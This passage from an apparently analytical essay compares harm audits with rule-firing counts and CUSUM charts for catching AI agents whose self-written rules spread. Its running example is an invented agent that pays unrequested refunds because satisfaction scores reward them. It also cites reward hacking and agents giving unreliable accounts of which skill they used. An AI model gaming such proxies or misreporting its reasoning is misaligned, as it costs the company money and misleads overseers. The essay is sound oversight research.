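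4. Δ must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, or (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n.

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

which is the formula in Chalmers' *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model*, a handout from the Swedish university. Since Δ = f × h, where h is the harm per firing,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/(h² × f²)

With σ, h and the two error rates fixed, the required sample size n grows as 1/f². Halving f halves the rise in average harm, and the auditor then needs four times as many conversations to detect it, because the random error in the average shrinks only as 1/√n.

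The table applies the formula to the refund rule, using 0.8416 instead of the rounded 0.84. The last two columns show how long it takes to collect enough conversations if the auditor knows the cost of all 10,000 conversations a week, or of only 500 a month.

| f | Rise in average cost | Episodes needed | Time with every episode | Time at 500 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £0.005 | 125.6 million | 241 years | 21,000 years |
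| 1% | £0.05 | 1.26 million | 2.4 years | 209 years |
| 5% | £0.25 | 50,200 | 5 weeks | 8.4 years |
| 20% | £1.00 | 3,140 | 2 days | 6 months |

The first row needs 40,000 times as many episodes as the last because f is 200 times smaller. No rule would stay at 0.1% for the 241 years an auditor would need to collect that data, so the practical question is how far f would have risen before a month's data was enough.

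In the earlier illustration, the odds of the refund rule firing double every month up to a ceiling of 40% of conversations. An auditor who knows the cost of all 43,000 conversations in a month would have an 80% chance of detecting a 27p rise in the mean cost per conversation, or f = 5.4%. The rule reaches that level in about the sixth month. An auditor with 500 conversations a month would need a rise of £2.51, or f = 50%, for the same chance of detection. That is above the ceiling, so the monthly test would never reach 80% power, however long the rule spread.

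With f at 20%, the 500-conversation test would raise an alarm only about one month in five, even though the sample would contain about 100 unjustified refunds. The test averages cost across all the conversations, so ordinary variation in cost can hide the £5 refunds. Counting the refunds instead would avoid most of that variation.

### When the assumptions are less generous

An auditor who is looking only for increases in harm can use a one-sided test, which cuts the required sample by about a fifth, to 99 million episodes at f = 0.1%. Most other realistic changes make the test slower.

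Few companies know their baseline exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from a sample of earlier conversations, each of the two samples must be twice as large as the single sample needed when the baseline is known, according to the Chalmers handout, because both samples vary by chance. At f = 0.1%, the auditor would need about 251 million conversations from before the rule appeared and another 251 million from after.

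The baseline also moves if the auditor compares each month's average with the previous month's. Each month's refunds then become part of the next month's baseline, so only the latest increase counts as a change. Using every conversation, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a jump of 7.6 percentage points in f, but the largest monthly jump in the illustration is 6.8 points, between the eighth and ninth months. Several large jumps in a row would probably still trigger an alarm at some stage, but by then the rule would be firing in more than a tenth of all conversations.

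Conversations may not be independent either. If a courier's van breaks down, dozens of customers may have similar complaints on the same day, and the auditor learns less from them than from the same number of unrelated conversations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines this problem in tests of language models, where several questions often concern one passage of text. On one reading test, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if every question were independent. If the refund data were that clustered, the auditor would need about nine times as many conversations.

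Miller also works through a power calculation for comparing two models and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions. In his example, about that many are enough to detect a difference of 3 percentage points. But 1,000 conversations are much too small a sample for auditing the refund rule. They would reveal it only if it added £1.77 to the average cost, which would require f to be 35%.

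### Cases too small to review

Many companies find problems by investigating any single case that seems serious enough, such as a refund above £50 or a conversation that ends in a complaint, rather than by relying on averages. (These thresholds are invented too.) The refund rule never triggers either check. At twelve months it would fire about 3,600 times a week, but each refund would still be £45 below the limit and accepted by a satisfied customer.

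The company could apply its threshold to every conversation, rather than a sample, and still find nothing, because a rise in f makes small cases more frequent without making them larger. Lowering the threshold to £5 would catch the unjustified refunds, but it would also send reviewers every justified refund of £5 or more, and they would need a way to tell the two apart.

Research on rare AI failures often assumes that one case is enough to cause alarm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) say an evaluation flags a risk if any response shows the unwanted behaviour. That makes sense for one of their examples, in which a model explains how to make chlorine gas. In the refund example, the rule will almost certainly fire at least once in the first week, but nobody would treat a single case as an emergency.

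### Audits carried out once

An audit before launch can't find the refund rule, because the agent hasn't written it yet. An audit in the first week could cover every conversation and find ten unjustified refunds, totalling £50. The company might reasonably accept that loss, but the figure, though correct, would be out of date within a few months.

Better forecasting may not solve this. Jones and colleagues note that evaluations contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They estimate how often each query elicits a harmful response by asking it many times, then extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small set to the riskiest in a much larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. But the method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution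 and go to the same model, and the researchers say that data from a trial release can't account for shifts over time. The refund rule's f rises because the agent changes, so a forecast of what the present agent would do with more customers would miss most of the growth.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried a more realistic audit at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the unreleased model write the next response. An automated grader then estimated how common each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would be. The 60 estimates, across three releases, were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates found after release.

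The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning credit without doing the task as intended). The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the rate after release was 35.2. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, so it isn't an example of a spreading rule, but it shows how far a careful estimate can be from the rate in real use.

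Williams and colleagues also found that the rates of these behaviours often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. They caution that changes to the system's instructions in the same period may explain some of this. Even so, a single measurement would have described some of the behaviours poorly. The study didn't involve agents that write their own rules, and its simulation generates only one response per conversation, so it would miss a rule that an agent writes after hundreds of conversations.

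However, the rates of 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If a product's behaviour is that stable, one good audit could remain useful for a long time.

### When reviewers share the agent's blind spot

Williams and colleagues distinguish between examining enough conversations and recognising misbehaviour in them. A larger sample helps only with the first. In their study, GPT-5 graded the responses both before and after release. If it had consistently missed some kind of misbehaviour, its measured rate would have been low both times, and the forecast would have looked accurate. They therefore also propose searching for new kinds of misbehaviour after release, but auditors must still be able to recognise what they find.

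The problem is worse if reviewers judge conversations by the score that misled the agent. In one prompt that Shao and colleagues wrote for their customer-service cases, an interaction succeeds if the customer's satisfaction reaches 90 out of 100. The agent's memory lists an average satisfaction of 98 for refunds and averages between 15 and 45 for the other actions. One customer in the records asked only about the return policy, received a refund, and rated the conversation 99. A reviewer who applied the same definition of success to that record would conclude that the agent had done very well.

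Suppose the refund agent's reviewers also use customer ratings. As in the earlier example, conversations with an unjustified refund average 4.8 out of 5, and similar ones without it average 4.2. At f = 20%, the rule raises the overall average by 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the same power formula shows that reviewers need about 545 conversations to detect this increase, far fewer than the 3,140 the auditor needs to detect the harm. The reviewers would wrongly conclude that the agent had improved, and collecting more ratings would only make them more confident.

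If reviewers recognise only one unjustified refund in ten, the average harm they record per firing falls from £5 to 50p. Because n is proportional to 1/h², they would need 100 times as many conversations to detect it against the same background variation.

Measuring cost is noisy, but it avoids this blind spot because the company's accounts record the £5 whatever the customer or reviewer thinks of it. But many harms leave no such record. If the agent had learned to reassure customers with slightly inaccurate delivery dates, the company might have only customer ratings to go on, and those could stay high for some time.

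### Where harm audits work well

Harm per firing matters as much in the formula as frequency does. If the rule gave away £500 each time instead of £5, at f = 0.1% the average cost would rise by 50p and the formula would give about 12,600 conversations. The true number would be nearer 15,000 because such large losses make costs more variable, but the agent handles that many in a week and a half. In practice, the first £500 refund would probably prompt someone to investigate.

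If a fraction f of episodes contain harm that a reviewer can't mistake, the rule of three implies that a random sample of 3/f episodes has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An agent that deleted customers' accounts in 0.1% of episodes would therefore be easy to catch by looking for harm in a sample of 3,000 episodes, compared with the 125.6 million needed to detect the refund rule through average cost.

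Harm audits also work when a mild rule is already common. At f = 20%, an auditor who has an accurate baseline and knows the cost of every conversation could expect to detect the refund rule within days. A company that starts auditing late, or takes over an existing agent, could therefore learn a lot from a simple check on costs.

Late detection isn't always expensive. In the monthly doubling illustration, the refund rule costs about £18,000 over its first six months, by which time a full monthly check of costs would probably find it. The rule would cost about that much in a single week at the end of the year. If the company cared only about money, and its accounts recorded all of the harm, it might reasonably decide that six months was soon enough.

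## What would tracking triggering frequency involve, and would it warn earlier?

An auditor could count how often a rule is triggered instead of measuring the harm it causes. The refund rule's weekly count doubles whenever its triggering frequency, f, doubles, even if nobody recognises any refund as a mistake. The agent's program has to look up a rule before the model can use it, so the program could log every retrieval with almost no extra work.

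### What the log needs

For each rule and each week, an auditor needs five numbers:

- Episodes: how many the agent handled in total. Without this, a spreading rule looks the same as a busy week.
- Eligible: how many episodes met the condition the rule had when the agent first saved it.
- Retrieved: in how many episodes the program put the rule in front of the model.
- Followed: in how many of those the agent did what the rule advises. These are the firings.
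- Breadth: in how many kinds of task the agent followed the rule.

The retrieved and followed counts can differ widely. In *OpenSkillEval* (2026), agents explicitly read a relevant skill file in only about 48% of a sample of tasks, even though it was installed where they would look for it. How often a skill is used also depends on the model. *SkillsBench* (2026) reports that, when both models ran in a program called OpenHands, GPT-5.5 used a skill supplied with the task in 240 of 261 trials and Kimi K2.6 did so in 151. A company that switched models could therefore see its rules fire over 50% more often without any change to the rules, so the log should also record which model was running.

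An agent can read a skill without following it. A workable estimate of how often the agent follows the refund rule is the number of conversations in which the program retrieved the rule and the agent then paid £5. Uses of a rule about tone or emphasis would be harder to count, and someone might have to read a sample of conversations.

Deciding eligibility takes the most judgement. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), a plan for 20,400 trials of how reliably coding agents pick up relevant skills, points out that a trace can establish whether the agent invoked a skill, but not whether it should have, which depends on whether the skill was relevant. Similarity scores don't settle relevance either, and *Skill-V* (2026), a skill library, treats closeness in meaning and fitness for the task as separate questions. *Skill Roulette* would also test whether merely making a skill available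 changes how often an agent takes an action nobody requested. If it does, a rule could influence episodes in which the log shows no use of it.

Whoever designs the log also has to decide what counts as the same rule. *R²Orch* (2026), a training method for agents that coordinate other agents, files its records under a skill's identifier, version and a fingerprint of its text, so a revised skill starts with no records. This makes it easier to judge whether a revision helps, but if the agent rewrote the refund rule every month, an auditor would see a series of short records and no growth. A habit that spreads through copied transcripts is even easier to miss, because 40 refunds a week might come from 40 transcripts that the program retrieved once each. The auditor needs totals for each rule together with everything derived from it or, if that can't be traced, for each type of action, such as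 unrequested £5 refunds.

### Why breadth matters

f can rise without a rule widening, as in the earlier example of a postal strike. To tell such a rise from one caused by widening, let m be each kind of task's share of all episodes, and g the share of that task's episodes in which the rule fires. Then f is the sum of m × g over all kinds of task. A change in the mix of tasks changes the m's, while a widening rule changes the g's.

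In this invented log, f rises from 0.1% to 0.4% in both cases.

| | Week 0 | Week 8, postal strike | Week 8, wider rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Eligible | 12 | 48 | 12 |
| Retrieved | 11 | 44 | 55 |
| Followed | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Kinds of task | 1 | 1 | 4 |

During the strike, four times as many customers have late parcels, and the agent still follows the rule in 83% of those conversations. With the wider rule, late parcels are no more common than before, but the agent follows the rule for 10 of 12 late parcels, 12 of 15 misdeliveries, 15 of 25 dented boxes and 3 of 20 wrong items. It follows the rule 40 times in total and only 12 parcels are late, so at least 28 of those uses fall outside the original condition.

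The mix of tasks can greatly affect how often an agent uses its skills. *SkillAny* (2026) found that 31% of an agent's steps used a retrieved skill on GitLab tasks, compared with 56% on shopping tasks. If an agent moved from GitLab tasks to shopping tasks, its use of skills could nearly double without any rule becoming broader.

Breadth has weaknesses as a measure. A rule that occasionally fires by accident will fire on more kinds of task as traffic grows, so an auditor might count only kinds with at least three firings, or compare the g's directly. The task labels should come from outside the agent and stay fixed. If the agent files misdeliveries and dented boxes under "delivery complaint" along with late parcels, the log won't show much of the widening. A rule can also widen within one kind of task, for example when its limit drops from three days late to one. Breadth would then stay at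 1, but firings would outnumber eligible episodes.

### What agents already record

Some products record part of this. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, can send the owner a time-stamped event whenever it uses a skill. The event records whether the model chose the skill, the user asked for it, or another skill called it. This distinction is useful because a user's own requests don't show that the agent is applying a skill more widely. By default, Claude Code replaces the names of user-defined skills with "custom_skill", so an owner who doesn't change that setting would get one total for all of them. DX's *claude_code_skill_breakdowns* describes a database table in a commercial analytics product that stores daily counts of these events by skill.

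Hermes keeps a running total of how many times it has loaded each skill into a conversation, along with the date of last use. An owner could copy these totals every week and subtract the previous week's to get a weekly count of retrievals. Nous Research uses the record to archive skills that have been idle for 30 days. The method in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also logs how often the agent retrieves each memory, and one version makes frequently retrieved memories more likely to stay in the store. That version would help preserve a spreading rule, even though the same retrieval count could have revealed the spread.

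Companies may also start counting too late. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes an agent that helped run an industrial recommendation system for 78 days. Its developers have counts for each command, such as 877 database reads, but they added logging for each skill late in that period, so an auditor would have no baseline for skills from the early weeks. We know of no product or paper that keeps all five numbers for each rule and raises an alarm when one of them grows.

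### Sampling compared with counting

Suppose an auditor wants to tell f = 0.2% from f = 0.1% by checking random conversations from two periods. With the 5% significance level and 80% power used earlier for harm, the number needed from each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998] / 0.001²

or about 23,500. A reviewer who reads 500 conversations a month would need almost four years per period. Even so, 23,500 is far fewer than the 251 million conversations per period needed to detect the same doubling through average cost.

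A complete log records all 10,000 conversations a week, so it covers more than 23,500 in under two and a half weeks, and nobody has to read them. It gives the exact number of past retrievals, but that number still fluctuates from week to week. A rule that averages ten firings a week will fire 16 or more times in about one week in 20 by chance, so one high week is weak evidence that the rate has risen. The auditor needs a way to combine evidence from several weeks.

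### The cumulative sum chart

E. S. Page published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. It keeps a running total of how far recent counts exceed what the auditor would expect. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* describes the version for counts, which an auditor could apply to the refund rule.

1. Choose a baseline, here 10 firings a week, and an alternative worth detecting, here 20.
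2. Calculate a reference value, k, which lies between them: k = (20 − 10) / ln(20/10) = 10/0.693 = 14.4.
3. Start the total, C, at zero. Each week, add that week's count, Y, and subtract k. If the result is negative, set it to zero: C ← max(0, C + Y − k).
4. Raise an alarm when C passes a threshold, H.

The reference value comes from dividing the probability of a week's count, Y, at a rate of 20 by its probability at a rate of 10. If counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events, the logarithm of that ratio is Y × ln 2 − 10, which is zero when Y is 14.4. A higher count is more probable at a rate of 20, and a lower one at a rate of 10. Setting negative totals to zero keeps a run of quiet weeks from offsetting a later rise.

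Suppose expected firings double every four weeks, and the auditor uses an illustrative threshold of 10.

| Week | Expected firings | Firings minus 14.4 | C | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | −2.5 | 0 | 0.12% |
| 2 | 14.1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.14% |
| 3 | 16.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.17% |
| 4 | 20.0 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 0.20% |
| 5 | 23.8 | 9.4 | 17.4 | 0.24% |

The total passes 10 in week 5, when f is about 0.24%. Real counts will vary around these averages, so the alarm would usually come in week 4, 5 or 6. By the end of week 5 the rule has cost the company about £430. If the rule kept growing at roughly the same rate, a full monthly check of average cost would probably not detect it until the sixth month, after losses of about £18,000. In this example the count gives a much earlier warning, but it shows only that the rule is firing more often, so someone still has to find out whether that matters.

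The chart also works for both sudden and slow growth. If an edit widened the rule overnight and firings jumped from 10 to 100, C would reach 85.6 in the first week. If firings doubled every six months, C would stay near zero for about three months and pass 10 in about week 21, when f would be 0.175%.

Detecting the rule in that slow case depends on keeping the baseline fixed. *FluBreaks*, which looks for flu epidemics in internet search data, takes its baseline from seven recent weeks, with a one-week gap before the current week. This suits flu, which is seasonal. With the slowly spreading refund rule, the baseline would have risen to about 15 by week 21 and the reference value to about 19, so the 17.5 firings expected that week would add nothing to the total.

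### Setting the threshold

The example used a threshold of 10 for convenience, but an auditor should choose the threshold based on how many false alarms are tolerable. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka* does this for weekly reports from field vets, setting the reference value and threshold so that one false alarm is expected every 52 weeks.

The average time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, and *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* gives an approximation for it. For the refund rule, each extra point on the threshold roughly doubles that time. These figures assume the true rate stays at 10 firings a week, and the last column assumes 1,000 rules like this one that vary independently.

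| Threshold | Week of alarm if the rule is spreading | Time between false alarms, one rule | False alarms with 1,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | About 60 weeks | About 16 a week |
| 10 | 5 | About 6,000 weeks | One every 6 weeks |
| 13 | 5 | About 50,000 weeks | About one a year |

A threshold of 3 would keep false alarms to about one a year for a single rule, but with 1,000 rules it would produce about 16 a week, and the auditor would probably soon stop investigating them. Raising the threshold to 13 brings the total back to about one a year and delays the real alarm by only a week, because a rule that keeps doubling soon passes any moderate threshold. Testing each of 1,000 unchanged rules at the 5% level instead would produce about 50 false alarms every time.

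Real libraries would be harder to monitor. A postal strike could raise the counts for dozens of rules at once, so alarms would arrive in clusters. Many rules also fire much less than ten times a week. If a rule goes from one firing a week to two, the reference value is 1.44 and the total grows by only about 0.56 a week, so it would take 18 weeks to reach the threshold of 10. A lower threshold would raise the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms.

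The baseline is an estimate, and errors in it can greatly change how often false alarms occur. If the auditor assumes 10 firings a week and the true rate is a steady 12, the time between false alarms at a threshold of 10 falls from about 6,000 weeks to about 200. An estimate from four weeks of data can easily be off by that much. A newly saved rule has no history, so the auditor may have to choose a ceiling, such as the number of eligible episodes, and watch for firings above it.

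### The Library Drift study

The closest thing to a working version is Ratchet, which Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026, *Library Drift*) built to study libraries that agents write for themselves. (A different Zhang and colleagues studied rewritten lessons.) Ratchet uses Claude Opus 4.7 with fixed weights to write, choose and retire skills. The paper defines library drift as the point at which an agent passes fewer tasks with its library than without one. The study therefore looked for lost performance, whereas the refund rule would improve the agent's score.

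They used MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. They dropped those that the model solved in all five preliminary runs and drew 100 from the rest, 60 for learning and 40 for testing. The model answered each problem in a single call and could not run its code. Each experiment lasted 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated it three times. In each round, the system did the following:

1. A router gave each test problem one skill or none, and the model attempted it.
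2. The model attempted the learning problems in the same way.
3. A separate model call, the critic, examined each failure.
4. When at least three failures shared a pattern, another call wrote a skill to address it.
5. A curator scored the skills, retired the poor ones and kept at most 50 active.

The researchers tracked three signals. The first is each skill's contribution score, which is its successes minus its failures, divided by the number of trials in which the router supplied it. The second is the critic's judgment, for each failure, of whether the skill helped, hurt, made no difference or did not apply. The third is the share of test problems for which the router supplied at least one skill.

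The full system raised the pass rate from 25.8% at the start to an average of 58.4% over the last ten rounds. The researchers then changed one part at a time. Gains are the change, in percentage points, from the average of the first ten rounds to the average of the last ten.

| Version | Gain | Problems given a skill | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +32.8 | 73% | 50 |
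| Skills written but never supplied | +0.2 | 0% | 42 |
| Closest skill supplied, with no model to decline it | +7.7 | 98% | 42 |
| No guide to writing skills | +18.7 | 80% | 50 |
| Retirement on much less evidence | −1.9 | 19% | 2 |
| No merging of similar failure patterns | +37.4 | 80% | 50 |
| No check for patterns already covered | +36.3 | 70% | 50 |
| Up to 100 active skills | +31.7 | 75% | 100 |
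| Writing guide renewed every ten rounds | +37.2 | 74% | 50 |

The guide that keeps skills consistent in style mattered more than either check for duplicates. Frequent use of a library evidently doesn't always mean that it helps. The version that supplied a skill for 98% of problems gained less than a quarter as much as the full system, which used no skill about a quarter of the time.

In the version that retired skills on little evidence, only two skills were still active by round 30 and few problems were given one, while the pass rate declined only gradually. The researchers take this as proof that their signals give early warning. The evidence is thin, because the pass rate fell by only 1.9 points in total, on 40 problems. The signal was also a fall in use, caused by deleting skills too readily. The researchers suggest investigating when the share of problems given a skill drops below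 half, but a spreading rule would be used more often.

The experiments also did not test the failure they were meant to diagnose, because no version let the library grow without a limit or kept every skill forever. Doubling the limit barely changed the average gain, but gains varied more across the three runs, ranging from 17.2 to 44.0 points.

### Why the refund rule would survive

Ratchet retires a skill after at least 100 trials if its contribution score is −0.10 or lower. The score is twice the success rate minus 1, so this threshold means the skill succeeded in at most 45% of trials. The researchers use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray by chance, to put the margin of error at about 0.20 after 100 trials and 0.44 after the 20 that the hasty version required. Those margins are right for a quantity between 0 and 1, but the score runs from −1 to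 1, so at the same level of confidence the margin after 100 trials should be about 0.39.

Suppose the refund rule has fired 200 times and customers were happy in 180 of those conversations. Its score is (180 − 20)/200 = 0.80, far too high for the rule to be retired. The critic would not catch it either, because it examines only failures, and a conversation with an unjustified refund usually counts as a success. A rule that mostly helps but does a little harm the score doesn't measure will pass every check in the system.

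Even if the score treated each unjustified refund as a failure, Ratchet would wait for 100 trials before deleting the rule. At ten firings a week, that would take ten weeks and cost £500. The company could afford this for one rule. The hasty version shows why the researchers wanted plenty of evidence before any deletion.

The share of problems given a skill would also miss the refund rule, because it describes the library as a whole. The router supplies at most one skill per problem, so one rule could go from 1% of problems to 40% by displacing others while the total stayed at 73%. Ratchet already counts each skill's trials because it needs them for retirement, and plotting those counts by round would have given something close to a frequency log. Plotting them needs no model calls, whereas the critic made about 4,300 per run on top of the 10,000 that attempted problems. Zhang, Cui and colleagues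 note that they used only one benchmark and one model, and they leave multi-step agents to future research.

### Finding out what a rule adds

Like the AutoRefine-style score, the contribution score does not account for how often the model succeeds on similar tasks without the skill. If the model solves 26% of some problems unaided and a skill raises that to 40%, the skill's score is −0.20 and Ratchet would eventually retire it.

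Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by withholding skills at random. Their system, TrackRL, trains a model by having it attempt each task several times. For each skill TrackRL selects, a random draw decides whether a given attempt receives it. Suppose four of the five attempts with a skill succeed, and one of the three without it does. The success rates differ by 4/5 − 1/3, or about 47 percentage points in the skill's favour. Both groups face the same task, so its difficulty can't explain the gap. TrackRL averages these differences over many tasks, giving more weight to larger and better balanced groups, and removes a skill as harmful only when the upper end of the estimated range is below zero.

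This would not expose the refund rule if success still meant a happy customer. But randomly withholding the rule could make the frequency log more informative. In the retail test described earlier, removing a bad lesson cut the error rate only from 50% to 30%. If the refund rule behaved the same way, it would have caused only 16 of the refunds in 40 logged firings, and the agent would have paid the other 24 anyway. TrackRL can make such comparisons because it repeats each task during training. A live agent handles each conversation once, so the company would have to withhold the rule from a random share of the conversations in which the program retrieved it, then compare how often the agent paid £5 in the two groups.

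## Should audits track frequency instead of harm?

In the running example, counting how often rules fire exposes the refund rule in about its fifth week, even if reviewers mistake the refunds for good service. A full monthly check of average cost doesn't expose it until the sixth month.

An early warning is more useful if errors are easier to stop early. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that they are. In its simulations, agents answered factual questions from a store of records and saved their answers in the same store. The stores tended to end up either almost entirely false or almost free of falsehoods, and the first few steps largely determined which. With a fixed budget of verified records to add, the timing mattered more than the amount. But these agents retrieved records at random. Ranking records by similarity, as many real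 agents do, changed the share of runs that falsehoods took over by 50 percentage points, so these effect sizes may not carry over to real agents.

Auditors therefore have good reason to track frequency first, but they can't rely on it alone, for several reasons.

### Good rules spread too

If the agent learns to check the courier's tracking page before answering, its owner will want it to apply that rule as often as possible. A rising count doesn't distinguish this rule from the refund rule.

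Some systems spread rules on purpose. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that repeatedly try to improve machine-learning software. In one version, the program promoted skills based on how often the agent had selected them and how often they were present when it reached a new best result, then put the promoted skills into every later prompt. Results improved by 3.0% on average over a version without promotion, although an alarm based on retrievals would have gone off for every promoted skill. The refund rule might well be promoted too, since the agent uses it often and high ratings follow.

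A rising count can be useful even if most of the rules it flags are harmless, because it only has to show the auditor where to look. Suppose a library holds 1,000 rules, and over three months 50 are flagged for rising counts, of which 5 are harmful. The auditor now has 50 rules to examine instead of 1,000. If the owner deleted all 50 on the count alone, the library would also lose 45 harmless or useful rules.

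### Rules that change identity

An audit can track frequency only if the items it counts stay stable, but the skills in a library can change. *Before the Next Rollout* (2026) describes a skill library that grew from 54 skills to 72 over 150 rounds of training on a shopping test. Most of the accepted edits added a skill in the first 50 rounds and changed an existing one after that. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, lists ten operations that systems perform on their libraries, including merging, splitting and rewriting.

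Suppose the refund rule fires 20 times a week and a rule about apologising fires 30 times. The agent merges them into a new rule, which fires 60 times. The new rule has no earlier count to compare with, and both old counts drop to zero, as if the agent had stopped following those rules.

Recording a rule's lineage can partly solve this problem. The system in *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) saves every change to a skill as a separate entry in Git, a program that tracks changes to files, and records which task prompted the change. *SkillWiki* (2026) describes a shared repository that keeps changes traceable and reversible, and also collects usage statistics. With both change histories and usage statistics, an auditor could count how many times a rule and every rule derived from it fired.

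It is less clear how to divide the 60 firings between the two parents. If the auditor credits all 60 to each, the refund rule seems to have tripled when it may not have spread at all. Overcounting is probably the safer mistake, because a later check on harm can clear a false alarm, whereas a count that restarts at zero hides real growth. In their analysis of error reproduction, Wang and colleagues point out that a recorded parent shows only that the old rule was in the agent's context, not that it influenced what the agent did.

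The other option, counting every unrequested £5 refund, avoids these problems, but the auditor has to decide in advance which actions to count. That is fairly easy for payments, deletions and outgoing messages, because the agent makes them through tools that keep records, but much harder for a misleading tone or an optimistic delivery date.

### Habits that leave no look-up

Besides surviving in old transcripts, a habit can pass into the model itself through training. Li describes systems that distil skills into the model's weights, so the agent can follow a skill without retrieving it. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself, a change that a retrieval log would not have recorded.

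Auditors can't rely on the agent to say which rule it followed. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) describes an audit that checks the agent's answer. The auditor records the agent's decision before asking about skills, so that the question can't affect the decision. The agent also does each task without the skill. If it still credits a skill, its account of its reasoning is evidently unreliable.

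An auditor should compare how often the agent retrieves a rule with how often it does what the rule says. If the agent retrieves the refund rule a steady 40 times a week while unrequested refunds rise from 60 a week to 200, the habit is spreading by some other route, so deleting the written rule would achieve little. To find the route, the auditor could rerun some of the conversations without the old transcripts, and then with an earlier version of the model.

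### Rare but severe harm

Suppose another rule tells the agent to close accounts that look like duplicates. It fires in one conversation in 10,000, and each time it destroys records worth £20,000. Its harm per episode is 0.01% × £20,000, or £2, twice the refund rule's harm at a triggering frequency of 20%. If it keeps firing about once a week, the cumulative sum chart from the previous section has no growth to detect.

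A more sensitive frequency chart would not help, because the rule fires at a steady rate, f, and all the danger is in the harm per firing. The auditor needs a separate trigger for review, such as the first time any rule leads to an action that is hard or impossible to reverse. The owner can set this trigger before any harm occurs, because it depends on which tool the rule uses.

European law on medical devices already has separate reporting rules for serious and non-serious incidents. Under Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), manufacturers must report any statistically significant increase in the "frequency or severity" of non-serious incidents that could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. They must specify in advance how they will measure an increase and over what period. Serious incidents don't have to form a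 trend before manufacturers must report them. This is a precedent for tracking both frequency and harm, though it doesn't show how well the approach would work for software that rewrites its own rules.

### When harm per firing changes

A rule can be harmless where the agent learned it and dangerous elsewhere. In one of Shao and colleagues' cases, a medical agent that had earned good feedback for reassuring patients also reassured one who had been shot. Suppose such a rule is triggered harmlessly in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and then in two more that are emergencies. The triggering frequency rises from 10% to 10.02%, too small a change to notice, even though one in 501 uses of the rule could now lead to a death.

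An auditor measuring breadth would catch this if they counted a new kind of task the first time the rule fired on it. Waiting for three firings, as the previous section suggested for ordinary tasks, would be too slow here.

Average harm can also hide the problem. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a library of 103 skills on 15 tasks. The researchers ran each task 12 times, giving the agent a different random selection of skills each time, and compared its success with and without each skill. One skill told the agent to check that names matched its contacts before requesting money. The skill's measured effect on success ranged from a gain of 50 percentage points on tasks about shared expenses to a loss of 67 on tasks that involved a single app. On average, it lowered success by 3 points, so a curator who looked only at averages would have seen almost no effect.

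More than 90% of the skills had a gap of over 40 points between their best and worst tasks, but chance alone could produce gaps that large. Each comparison used about five runs with the skill and seven without, so its standard error could be as high as 29 points. With errors that large, the gap between the highest and lowest of 15 independent estimates would average about 100 points even if the skill had no effect, and with errors half as large, it would average about 50. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few runs to test individual comparisons.

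Their better evidence comes from using the estimates. Hiding the skills that seemed likely to hurt on the current task raised the agent's task completion rate by 7.5 points, while hiding the highest-scoring skills lowered performance by 4.7 points. The effect of a skill seems to depend on the task, though it is hard to say for how many skills.

Harm per firing can also change while the rule, its frequency and its scope stay the same. For example, if the company stops compensating customers for late parcels, a refund that used to be correct becomes a mistake. Jiang and colleagues reported in February 2026 that current systems mostly did not actively check for such changes. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) proposes a check that identifies the outside facts a skill relies on and monitors only those. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, compared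 with a false-alarm rate of 40% for simpler automated checks. An auditor could use such a check and also occasionally measure the harm from rules whose frequency is steady.

### Choosing by growth, then measuring harm

A two-stage audit would use each quantity for what it does well.

1. The program logs every firing, and the auditor charts the counts for each rule and each type of action. Growth in frequency or breadth raises an alarm.
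2. For each rule that raises an alarm, the auditor takes the conversations in which it fired and replays each of them twice from the same starting point, once with the rule and once without.
3. The auditor compares the harm in the two runs, separately for each kind of task where there are enough firings.

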